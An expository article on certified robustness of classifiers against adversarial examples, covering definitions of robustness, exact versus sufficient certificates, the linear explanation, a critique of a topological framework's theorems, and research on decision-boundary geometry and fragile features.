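# Certified robustness of classifiers against adversarial examples: sufficient and necessary conditions

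## What is an adversarial example, and what does a robustness certificate prove?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that its true class stays the same, but a classifier's answer changes. For example, adding a few harmless keywords to a malicious PDF can get it past a malware filter, and changing a photograph by less than a viewer can see can make an image classifier label it an ostrich. Both examples date from 2013. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, describes how researchers have since proposed one defence after another, only for better attacks to defeat them. A robustness certificate partly solves this problem by proving that, for one particular input, no change up to a stated size alters the classifier's answer. The proof's value depends on its assumptions and on whether the condition behind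 it is only sufficient for robustness or also necessary.

### Scores, boundaries and the size of a change

A classifier takes a list of numbers and outputs one of a fixed set of classes. The list may hold the 784 brightness values of a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, or the counts of keywords in a file. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. For a two-class classifier with a single score, these are the inputs with a score of zero.

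How near an input lies to the boundary depends on how distance is measured. A change that only adds 0.3 to one coordinate and subtracts 0.4 from another has an l0 size of 2 (the number of coordinates changed), an l1 size of 0.7 (the sum of the absolute changes), an l2 size of 0.5 (the Euclidean length) and an l-infinity size of 0.4 (the largest single change). These measures are called norms, although l0 is not strictly one. All inputs within a given distance of the original, called the radius, form a perturbation ball. In two dimensions, the ball is a diamond under l1, a circle under l2 and a square under l-infinity (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, in *SoK*, a survey of certified defences). An l-infinity limit suits cases where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, while an l0 limit suits cases where an attacker can change a few pixels completely.

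A threat model specifies the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) sets out the usual division between white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters, and black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. This knowledge matters a great deal for attacks but hardly at all for certificates, because a proof about every point in a ball holds however the attacker picks the point.

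### How the problem came to light

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made the security side of the discovery in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017. They trained malware filters on PDF files, describing each file by its keyword counts. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so their attacker could only raise the counts. The attack used the slope of the classifier's score to choose changes that lowered the score until the filter classified the file as harmless. Against a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the counts, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough. An attacker without access to the filter did only slightly worse by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

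Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and called the altered images "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest l2 change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they studied. Many of the altered images were also misclassified by networks with a different design or different training data. A comparison with random noise showed that the damage depends mostly on the direction of the change, not on its size alone. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel left handwritten digits barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero.

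### Three meanings of "robust"

A robust classifier is one without adversarial examples nearby, which the literature formalises in at least three ways. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort these definitions by what they compare the classifier's answer with. Let h be the classifier, c the oracle (the source of true labels, such as a human judge), x the original input and x′ any point in the ball around it. One definition requires h(x′) to equal h(x), so that the answer stays constant; another requires h(x′) to equal c(x′), so that the answer is correct at every point in the ball; and a third requires h(x′) to equal c(x), the original input's true label.

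A classifier's answer can be constant and still wrong. A filter that labels every file harmless gives the same answer at any radius, but it is wrong about every malicious file. A constant answer can also be wrong near an input that the model classifies correctly. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an image of a "3" into what people read as a "5" by changing only 20 pixels. Models with too much built-in constancy still output "3", which matches the original label but is wrong for the new image. Valid certificates do not rule out this error.

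The opposite failure requires a task in which tiny changes to an input can change its true label. In parity, the standard example, the label records whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that even the true labelling function fails the original-label test at every input if the attacker can flip a single bit.

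| Requirement at every x′ in the ball | "Harmless" for every file, x malicious | "3" turned into "5", answer still "3" | Perfect classifier for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer: h(x′) = h(x) | holds | holds | fails |
| Oracle agreement: h(x′) = c(x′) | fails | fails | holds |
| Original label: h(x′) = c(x) | fails | holds | fails |

The same rule can look very robust under one definition of an adversarial example and fragile under another. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the learned list has 100 bits and the true list has 5. On a random input, about half of the 100 bits are 0, so by their formula it takes 50 flips on average to change the rule's answer. Causing an error takes at most six. The attacker switches on the few bits of the true list, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the rule still outputs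 "no". Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that researchers often confuse such definitions and so arrive at contradictions that are only apparent.

The three notions agree when the classifier is correct at x and the true class is constant throughout the ball. Even if the true class varies within the ball, original-label robustness is equivalent to constancy plus a correct answer at x, since x belongs to the ball. Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both favour oracle agreement, under which a perfect classifier has zero risk. That seems to be the right goal, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that oracle agreement is usually impossible to measure because nobody has labelled the points in the ball.

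A robustness certificate proves that the classifier's prediction is constant throughout a ball around the input. Unless qualified, "robust at an input" means only this. Constancy is sufficient to rule out adversarial examples in the ball, but it is not necessary, because the prediction may change exactly where the true class does.

### Sufficient, necessary and exact conditions

A condition is sufficient for robustness if every input that meets it is robust, and necessary if every robust input meets it. A certificate always supplies a sufficient condition. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, call a certificate "exact" only if its condition is also necessary. For example, suppose an input is at distance 1.0 from the decision boundary and its certified radius is 0.6. A change of size 0.8 cannot alter the classifier's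 answer, but the certificate does not prove this. An exact certificate would have a radius of 1.0.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 1.1, the boundary is at most 1.1 away. A failed attack shows very little about the distance. Biggio and colleagues at first found neural networks much harder to evade than linear classifiers. They then saw that gradient descent had stalled because the networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary. Adding a second term that pulled the file towards known harmless files got the search moving again.

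A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a radius and tries to determine whether the input is robust. A sound verifier never calls a non-robust input robust, and a complete one also proves every robust input robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, describes soundness as the absence of missed violations and completeness as the absence of false alarms. Li and colleagues describe the task as a minimisation. The verifier looks for the smallest value, anywhere within the radius, of the true class's score minus a rival's, and the input is robust if that value is positive for every rival. A verifier that finds the exact minimum is complete. Other methods save computation by finding only a lower bound on the minimum, which keeps the proof sound but leaves some robust inputs unproved. A failure to certify an input therefore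 does not imply that it is vulnerable, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes.

Robust accuracy on a test set is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point in the ball around them. If, of 1,000 test images, a verifier certifies 520 correct answers and the best available attacks fail on 610, robust accuracy lies between 52% and 61%. The lower bound is called certified accuracy and the upper bound empirical robust accuracy. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that one counterexample inside the radius falsifies a certificate, whereas an empirical figure already allows for individual failures.

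### The linear classifier, where the certificate is exact

A linear classifier with two classes is simple enough to analyze by hand. Its score is g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant called the bias, and w·x means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Changing the input by δ changes the score by exactly w·δ. The dual norm of w is the largest shift in the score that a change of size 1 can produce. It depends on which norm measures the size of the change. The dual of l2 is l2 itself, the dual of l-infinity is l1, and the dual of l1 is l-infinity.

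A change of size r can therefore shift the score by at most r times the dual norm. As long as that product is smaller than |g(x)|, the sign cannot flip, which proves sufficiency. Some change of size r attains the maximum, so once the product reaches |g(x)| the attacker can bring the score to zero, which proves necessity. The distance to the boundary is exactly

distance = |g(x)| / (dual norm of w).

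Take weights (3, −4), bias 1 and input (2, 0.5). The score is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5.

- In l2, the dual norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the distance is 1. The nearest boundary point is (1.4, 1.3), where the score is 4.2 − 5.2 + 1 = 0.
- In l-infinity, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 5/7, about 0.71. The attacker lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by that same amount.
- In l1, the dual norm is 4 and the distance is 1.25, all of it spent on the second coordinate, which has the larger weight.

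With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for each rival class, using the difference between the predicted class's weights and the rival's, and keep the smallest distance.

Exactness assumes that the attacker can reach every point in the ball. Suppose the attacker can only increase coordinates, as with the PDF files. Raising the first coordinate helps the defender, so the attacker must add 1.25 to the second, making the true l2 distance for this attacker 1.25. The certified radius of 1 is still valid but no longer necessary. A certificate can therefore be exact for one threat model and only sufficient for a narrower one.

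### The linear explanation

The first influential theory of adversarial examples uses the same arithmetic. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce them, whereas early speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. If each of n coordinates may move by ε and the weights have average absolute value m, an attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n by moving every coordinate in the direction of its weight's sign. The shift grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε.

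A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose each weight has size 0.01 and each coordinate changes by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel and the shift is typically about 0.017, about 55 times smaller. This fits rather well with the comparison with noise in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments.

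Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they applied the same method to the local slope of the training loss, and an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting digits.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's premise that a network is roughly linear between an image and its adversarial version, and found that the path between them crosses many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. This undermines the explanation for deep networks, but not the result for linear models. Even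 in a linear model, though, a shift of 0.96 does not change the label of an input whose score is 5. The explanation shows how easily an attacker can move a score in high dimensions, but not why trained models leave so many inputs with scores small enough for this to matter.

### Robust without a certificate, certifiable without robustness

A classifier can be easy to certify without being robust. For the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, the distance to the boundary has a closed form at every input, so the model is as certifiable as a classifier can be, but at a radius of 0.25 it is robust at almost no input. Brau and colleagues call certifiability and robustness logically independent. They also give an example of the reverse, a model trained on heavily varied data, which may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove that it is robust.

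In this second case, "not certifiable" often reflects the method of proof. Li and colleagues report that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for models with purely empirical defences. Complete verifiers work only on small enough models, but they do find high robustness in some that have strong empirical defences. The incomplete verifiers' proofs take less computation but were too loose to show this robustness. Deep networks have no formula as simple as the linear one, so their certificates rest on bounds, such as a limit on how fast the scores can change. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a fragile model or a loose bound.

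## What does the topological account say makes a classifier robust?

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, compare the classifier with the oracle, whereas the linear explanation looks only at the classifier. On their account, adversarial examples exist because the classifier and the oracle use different features to measure similarity, so two images that look alike to a person can be far apart inside a network. They state their conditions in terms of topology, which describes which points are near one another without measuring the distance between them. They present one of these conditions as both sufficient and necessary for robustness. The idea is useful and explains some attacks well, but the proofs need stronger assumptions than the theorems appear to require, and the claim that the condition is necessary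 fails as written.

### Measuring one pair of inputs in two ways

Wang and colleagues split a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of features, and a simple decision rule, often linear, which turns the features into a class. In a deep network, the extractor is every layer except the last. They split the oracle in the same way. When the oracle is a human viewer, they appeal to neuroscience accounts of vision as a series of re-representations followed by a fairly simple decision. For PDF malware, the oracle can be a sandbox, a virtual machine that opens the file and records what it does. Sandboxes are slow, so people train classifiers to do the job instead.

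Each extractor defines a distance between two inputs, which is the distance between their extracted features. The classifier's extractor gives the classifier distance, d₁(x, x′), and the oracle's gives the oracle distance, d₂(x, x′). Both are pseudometrics, meaning that they behave like ordinary distances except that two different inputs can be at distance zero. For example, if a viewer ignores the background of a handwritten digit, the oracle distance between the original image and a copy with one background pixel repainted is 0.

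Let h be the classifier and c the oracle, as before, and let δ₂ be a small threshold. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x when

h(x′) ≠ h(x), c(x′) = c(x) and d₂(x, x′) < δ₂.

This definition does not include the size of the change in pixels. Most earlier definitions used a norm in place of d₂, which assumes that the oracle compares images the way the norm does.

Strong-robustness means that such pairs are rare. Given two inputs with the same true class and an oracle distance below δ₂, the probability that h assigns them the same class must exceed 1 − η, for some small η. Pairs with different true classes do not count, so a classifier that still labels an image "3" after it has become a "5" does not violate the definition. A classifier that always matches the oracle is strong-robust at any threshold. So is one that assigns every input the same class, though Wang and colleagues note that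 such a model is useless.

### The four theorems

Three of the four theorems depend on whether the classifier is "continuous almost everywhere". Wang and colleagues use this phrase in an unusual sense, to mean that, with probability 1, the classifier assigns the same class to two inputs whose classifier distance is below a threshold δ₁. A pair that breaks this rule is called a boundary pair.

- Theorem 4.2 gives a sufficient condition. If h is continuous almost everywhere and the two feature spaces are topologically equivalent, h is strong-robust. Equivalence here means that d₁(x, x′) < δ₁ exactly when d₂(x, x′) < δ₂.
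- Theorem 4.3 is also only sufficient. It drops the continuity assumption and requires instead that boundary pairs have probability below η among the pairs that the oracle finds close and puts in the same class.
- Theorem 4.4 is the "if and only if". When h is continuous almost everywhere, it is strong-robust exactly when the classifier's topology on the inputs is "finer" than the oracle's. Wang and colleagues spell this out as a one-way implication: if d₂(x, x′) < δ₂, then d₁(x, x′) < δ₁.
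- Theorem 4.5 gives a sufficient condition for classifiers that are not continuous almost everywhere. It combines the one-way implication with the same limit on boundary pairs. Wang and colleagues leave open what would be necessary in this case.

The condition is sufficient because inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier, and inputs that are close for the classifier get the same class. This argument doesn't depend on the decision rule, so Wang and colleagues conclude that feature extraction determines robustness.

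### One feature too many

Suppose the oracle uses a single feature, a, and outputs "yes" when a is positive. The classifier uses a and a second feature, b, and outputs "yes" when a + b is positive. In the data, b rises and falls with a, so the classifier makes no mistakes on the test set. An input with a = 1 and b = 1 has a score of 2. If an attacker lowers b to −1.5, the score falls to −0.5 and the classifier's output changes to "no". The classifier distance between the two inputs is 2.5, but the oracle distance is 0 because a has not changed.

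Corollary 5.1 generalises the example. If the classifier's feature space contains the oracle's and has at least one extra dimension, and both distances are norms, then the classifier is not strong-robust, however accurate it is. Wang and colleagues sort classifiers into four cases on this basis:

| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some unnecessary ones, and it misses some necessary ones | no | no |
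| All the necessary ones, plus unnecessary ones | no | yes |
| Exactly the oracle's features | yes | yes |
| Only necessary ones, but not all of them | yes | no |

"Accurate" in the second row can only mean accurate on ordinary data, where b tracks a, since a perfect classifier is always strong-robust.

The paper's best real example is an attack that evaded two learned PDF malware filters every time. Sandbox tests confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. The filters had relied on superficial features, such as whether the file has a long comment section. Spammers similarly add words in a font too small for the reader to notice. Wang and colleagues also suggest that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks pick up similar unnecessary features, which is plausible, but they do not test it.

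How much harm an extra feature does depends on its weight and its range. If the classifier's score becomes a + 0.01b and b varies only between −2 and 2, the attacker can flip only inputs with a within 0.02 of zero. Corollary 5.1 assumes that features can take any value, so an attacker facing a = 1 can push b below −100. Pixel values, however, are bounded. Wang and colleagues also claim that a classifier continuous almost everywhere is either strong-robust or robust almost nowhere, but the classifier with bounded b is vulnerable only on a thin strip of inputs. The corollary does not settle whether trained networks rely heavily on predictive but fragile features, which is an empirical question.

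### The network experiments

Wang and colleagues compared random and directed changes to the inputs of five image networks. They raised or lowered every pixel by the same number of brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. They picked the directions either at random or with the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack. A one-level change left a deep residual network's accuracy at 94.1% when the directions were random, but cut it to 58.3% when they came from the attack.

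They also tried Siamese training, a defence that follows from the theory. The network receives an image and a randomly perturbed copy, and training penalises the distance between their features. This reduces the classifier distance where the pixel distance is small. The table shows the accuracy of a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes.

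| Change per pixel (levels) | Random signs | Directed attack | Directed attack after Siamese training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 78.1% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 37.7% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 93.8% | 20.9% | 66.0% |

On handwritten digits the gain was much smaller. At ten levels, Siamese training raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.8%, while adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, reached 95.6%.

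Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between random and directed changes to the network's feature space stretching a few pixel directions far more than the rest. They may be right, but the linear explanation predicts a similar gap even for a linear classifier that uses exactly the oracle's features, so the experiments do not favour the topological explanation over the linear one. The Siamese results are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and rather loose ones, since they come from a single one-step attack, which can fail because the features are nearly flat around an image.

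The random-signs column also points to a problem with the definition of strong-robustness. For a finite set of inputs, Wang and colleagues calculate the probability in the definition as a share of pairs, so it is an average. If l-infinity distance replaces the oracle's, the undefended VGG network would probably satisfy the definition with quite a small η, since random changes of ten levels barely affect it. But a directed attack of the same size lowers its accuracy to 21%. Strong-robustness with η above zero is not a certificate, because a certificate has to cover every point in the ball.

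### What the proofs assume

The appendix defines the continuity assumption with a threshold that may differ from one input to the next, but the proofs use one threshold, δ₁, for all inputs. The per-input version is mild. If a network's scores are continuous, every input off the decision boundary satisfies it, and the boundary itself normally has probability zero. A single δ₁ is much more demanding because it requires a gap between the classes in feature space. This margin assumption already contains much of the robustness that the theorem is supposed to explain.

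A boundary of probability zero does not provide this gap. Suppose a classifier assigns classes by the sign of one feature, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The boundary at 0 has probability zero, yet about 2.6% of random pairs less than 0.1 apart lie on opposite sides. Wang and colleagues argue that deep networks meet their assumption because a network can multiply the size of a change in its input by at most some constant W. This limits how far the scores can move, but near the boundary a very small move is enough to change the class.

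Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that a classifier with one fixed robustness radius everywhere must give every input the same label if continuous paths of realistic images connect all the inputs. Suppose such a path, 10 units long, leads from a "2" to a "7", and every classification must hold within a radius of 0.1. If images are placed along the path slightly less than 0.1 apart, each must get the same label as the one before it, so after about a hundred steps the classifier has to call the "7" a "2". The same argument applies to Wang and colleagues' δ₁ when the extractor is continuous and the data fill a connected region. Avoiding this result requires empty space between the classes, which is a condition on the data distribution.

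The word "finer" in Theorem 4.4 is also backwards. For a given distance, a set of inputs is open if every point in it has some ball around it that stays inside the set. The topology is the collection of all open sets, and a finer topology has more of them, which is the textbook definition given in the paper's appendix. If closeness for the oracle implies closeness for the classifier, then the classifier makes no distinctions that the oracle does not, so its topology is coarser than the oracle's or equal to it.

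A constant classifier, whose extractor sends every input to the same point, shows this. All classifier distances are 0, so the only open sets are the empty set and the whole input space, which is the coarsest topology possible. The one-way implication holds and the classifier is strong-robust, yet "finer" would exclude it. The proof makes the same mistake. It takes an oracle ball that is open for the classifier and concludes that a small classifier ball surrounds it, but openness only guarantees small classifier balls inside it. Replacing "finer" with "coarser" corrects the wording and fits the result on unnecessary features, since an extra feature lets the classifier draw more distinctions than the oracle does.

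The necessity half has a more serious problem, because its proof assumes that two inputs more than δ₁ apart under the classifier's metric must receive different classes. Continuity implies only that close inputs share a class. Suppose the extractor computes two features, a and b, but the decision rule ignores b and answers "yes" when a is positive. Changing b can then move the features arbitrarily far without changing the answer. This classifier agrees with the oracle everywhere, so it is strong-robust, but it fails the supposedly necessary condition and counts as fragile under Corollary 5.1.

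The corollary is easy to repair by requiring that changing the extra feature alone can flip the class. The theorem is harder to repair, because removing features that the decision rule ignores deals with this example but still leaves inputs with scores of 5 and 50 far apart and in the same class. The proof works only if inputs more than δ₁ apart always get different classes. Combined with the continuity assumption, this makes "closer than δ₁" equivalent to "in the same class", so the theorem just restates the definition of robustness. Only the sufficient half still has real content.

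### Topology leaves out size

Corollary 5.2 states that if the classifier and oracle have the same feature space and both distances are norms, the classifier is strong-robust even if the norms differ. Wang and colleagues summarise this as "norm doesn't matter". The proof uses the standard fact that all norms on a finite-dimensional space produce the same open sets. This fact helps only if the classifier and oracle share a feature extractor, not just the same type of space. For example, one extractor might output feature a and the other a different feature b, even though both feature spaces are the number line.

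Even with a shared extractor, a change can have very different sizes under two norms with the same open sets. On a colour image with 3,072 coordinates, the l2 length of a change can be up to √3,072, or about 55, times its l-infinity length. An l-infinity change of 8/255 can therefore have an l2 length of about 1.74, and robustness to every l2 change of length 0.5 guarantees robustness only to l-infinity changes of up to about 2.3/255. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to state a radius.

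A more extreme example shows that equal topologies do not guarantee robustness at any useful radius. Suppose the oracle reads a number a between −1 and 1 and answers "yes" when it is positive. The classifier's extractor computes the pair (a, sin 1000a), and its decision rule answers "yes" when the second number is positive. The pairs form an unbroken, very wavy curve. Points converge on the number line exactly when the matching points converge on the curve, so the two topologies are identical. The classifier nevertheless changes its answer each time a moves by about 0.003. It satisfies the mild, per-input continuity condition, and only the requirement of a single δ₁ for all inputs rules it out.

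### Robustness as an open neighbourhood

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, define a classification as robust at an input if it holds throughout some open set containing that input. They deliberately leave out the radius. If an input has the classification but no such set exists, the input is a borderline case. They build a modal logic, which is ordinary logic with an added operator such as "necessarily", and use the operator to mean "robustly".

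The logic is simpler without a fixed radius. If a property holds robustly, then it holds, and its robustness is itself robust, because an open set contains a neighborhood of each of its points. The second rule fails for a fixed radius. Suppose the classifier answers "8" everywhere within 0.1 of an image and changes its answer just outside. An image near the edge of that ball is still classified as "8", but some images within 0.1 of it are not.

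Pichler and Tagliaferri also add a conditional, "robustly implies". One property robustly implies another when the first has at least one robust instance and every robust instance of it also has the second. In their example, the classifier labels five of eight digit images "8", and a person marks the three clearest of those five as robust. Only those three have two clear loops. "8" therefore robustly implies "two loops", but it does not imply "two loops" for all five images, because a badly drawn 8 may have an open loop. "7" robustly implies nothing, because nobody marked any 7 as robust.

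A person chooses the open sets in this example. Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that there is always a smallest topology containing the regions a modeller has declared robust, which adds no more robustness than the declarations require. To find the regions in practice, they suggest labelling some training images "robust 8" and others just "8", so that the classifier learns a core region inside a larger one. They describe no experiment with this scheme. The logic can help specify how a classifier should behave and check that the specification is consistent. It cannot certify a network, because the three clear 8s count as robust by declaration, regardless of whether an attack on them would succeed.

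Their reason for not using the ordinary topology of pixel space comes from Hornischer. Suppose a network outputs a probability and answers "stop sign" when it exceeds 0.9. If the output is continuous, the images it classifies as stop signs form an open set. Each of them therefore has a neighbourhood of images with the same classification, so every "stop sign" answer counts as robust, however the network was trained. That neighbourhood may be smaller than a computer can represent. The result is the same for all the usual norms, since they share one topology. Wang and colleagues take this as reassurance that the choice of norm is secondary, while Hornischer considers it part of the reason the radius-free notion of robustness is too weak. Hornischer finds a fixed radius too strong and sees more promise in a probabilistic notion, which requires a large enough share of randomly sampled neighbours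 to keep the classification. Like strong-robustness with η above zero, that notion tolerates adversarial examples if they are rare.

### When nobody knows the oracle's distance

Wang and colleagues concede that the oracle's feature space is hard to write down for most applications, especially when the oracle is a person. But some conclusions require very little knowledge of it. For example, one verified pair of inputs is enough to show that a classifier has an adversarial example. If an attacker lengthens the comment section of a malicious PDF, the filter now passes it, and a sandbox confirms that it is still malicious, then the filter has relied on something it should have ignored.

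Proofs of robustness are also possible when the classifier provably ignores part of the input. A filter that never reads comments gives the same answer however much text an attacker adds to them, so the proof needs no radius or norm. The oracle is needed only to confirm that comments do not affect whether a file is malicious. The proof does not cover other kinds of edits, which an attacker can still make.

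A topological condition gives no usable radius for changes to features that the classifier needs. Certifying robustness to those changes requires knowing how far a change of a given size can move the features or scores, and how far they are from the decision boundary. It also requires replacing the oracle's distance with a measurable one, usually a norm on pixels. Hornischer suggests that human similarity is probably coarser than pixel similarity, so that each image has some pixel radius within which people see little difference. The topology does not determine how large that radius is. The "3" that became a "5" after a change of 20 pixels shows that an l0 ball can easily be too large. A pixel ball can also exclude images that look almost the same to a viewer, because shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes many pixels by a lot.

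## Why do trained networks place their decision boundaries so close to the data?

A certified radius cannot exceed the distance to the decision boundary, so it must be small when the boundary is very close to the data, as it is in ordinary image networks. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times further away without changing the architecture, so the closeness is largely a result of training. Some researchers attribute it to patterns in the data that predict the class but are easy to alter. Others attribute it to the empty space around the data, where the network's predictions are not checked during training, or to a tendency of gradient descent to find fragile solutions. Most of these explanations are compatible, but they give different predictions about which attacks should transfer between networks and what would fix the problem.

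### How close the boundary is

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest l2 change that altered a network's answer, then the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on, until they had 50 directions for every image. An attacker needs only one direction, but the others show whether the boundary is close to the image in only a few isolated directions or in many. The table gives the accuracy that remains after a change of fixed length along some of these directions. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits.

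| Direction | Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, length 0.25 | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, length 2 | Ordinary MNIST network, length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.9% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2nd | 4.8% | 5.5% | 18.3% |
| 5th | 7.6% | 13.6% | 83.5% |
| 10th | 10.5% | 17.3% | 93.6% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, is just over one brightness level per coordinate. On CIFAR-10, networks are almost as vulnerable along the tenth direction as along the first, which counts against two older ideas: that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, and that the boundary has sharp protrusions. Adversarial training moves the whole boundary farther from the data and flattens it. It affected distance and curvature much more than the choice of architecture did.

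Paiton and colleagues call their digit results largely consistent with this, but the last column looks rather different because the boundary comes close in a few directions and then recedes quickly. Part of the difference may come from failed searches, since the optimiser had more trouble with digits, whose pixels are mostly at the limits of the allowed range. All the distances are upper bounds in any case.

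### Why random testing misses it

These networks would probably seem stable to someone who tested them with random noise. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) reports results for small networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Their median test accuracy was 95.8%, and attacks succeeded on about 90% of the test images they classified correctly. For each vulnerable image, the experimenters then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball with twice the radius of the smallest successful attack. Only 0.17% of the images were misclassified even once. At five times the attack's radius, the figure was 2.6%, compared with 5.1% for road signs and 13.4% for small pictures of clothing.

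Random changes rarely cross the boundary mostly because of the cancellation described in the linear explanation, which makes a random change to 3,072 coordinates about 55 times less effective than a directed one of the same length. A random change five times as long as the attack therefore covers only about 9% of the distance to a flat boundary, and would cross it only if its component in that direction were 11 standard deviations from the mean. A boundary that is close in 50 directions instead of one is hardly easier to cross at random, because those directions together account for about 1.6% of a random change's squared length.

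If the boundary were flat, we would expect no failures in 2,000 tries. The failures that occurred suggest that the boundary curves, or that other parts of it are nearby.

### Fragile features

The topological account left open whether trained networks rely on features that predict the class but are easy to change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is fragile ("non-robust" in their terms) if small, well-chosen changes to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards features for correlating with the label, even if they are fragile.

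Their main experiment starts with a training image, say of a dog. They alter it slightly so that a standard network answers "cat", and then label the altered image "cat". They do this to the whole training set, so nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They then train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary images with correct labels. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the original network, the new one should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It reached 63.3% accuracy when they picked the new labels at random, and 43.7% when they used a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. Normal training gives 95.3%.

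The fixed rule is the better test because it consistently pairs the images' visible content with the wrong label, so a network that learned from visible content would fail on clean images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on clean images after training on the randomly relabelled data, so robust features explain some of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule data, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance.

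*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn from unaltered images that are all mislabelled, and considers the relabelling experiment a special case of learning from a model's errors. This seems right, but it does not weaken the argument much. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that a model's errors reflect the features it uses. If a mediocre model labels a horse on grass "frog", a model trained on that label learns to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and that association often holds.

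*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raises the most serious objection. Nakkiran built attacks that fool one network while avoiding perturbations that would fool ten others trained on the same task. Under an l-infinity limit, they succeeded 98.6% of the time but transferred to a fresh network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Repeating the relabelling experiment with these attacks gave 2.5% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial examples that carry no useful features therefore exist and are not hard to find if one looks for them.

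Nakkiran also constructed a task without any fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier is robust to changes of 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a residual network until it also fitted the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

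Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never meant to claim that fragile features were the only cause. Relying on fragile features is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. This thesis is weaker than the original paper's title suggests, but it is still important because it means that eliminating overfitting would not be enough to make networks robust.

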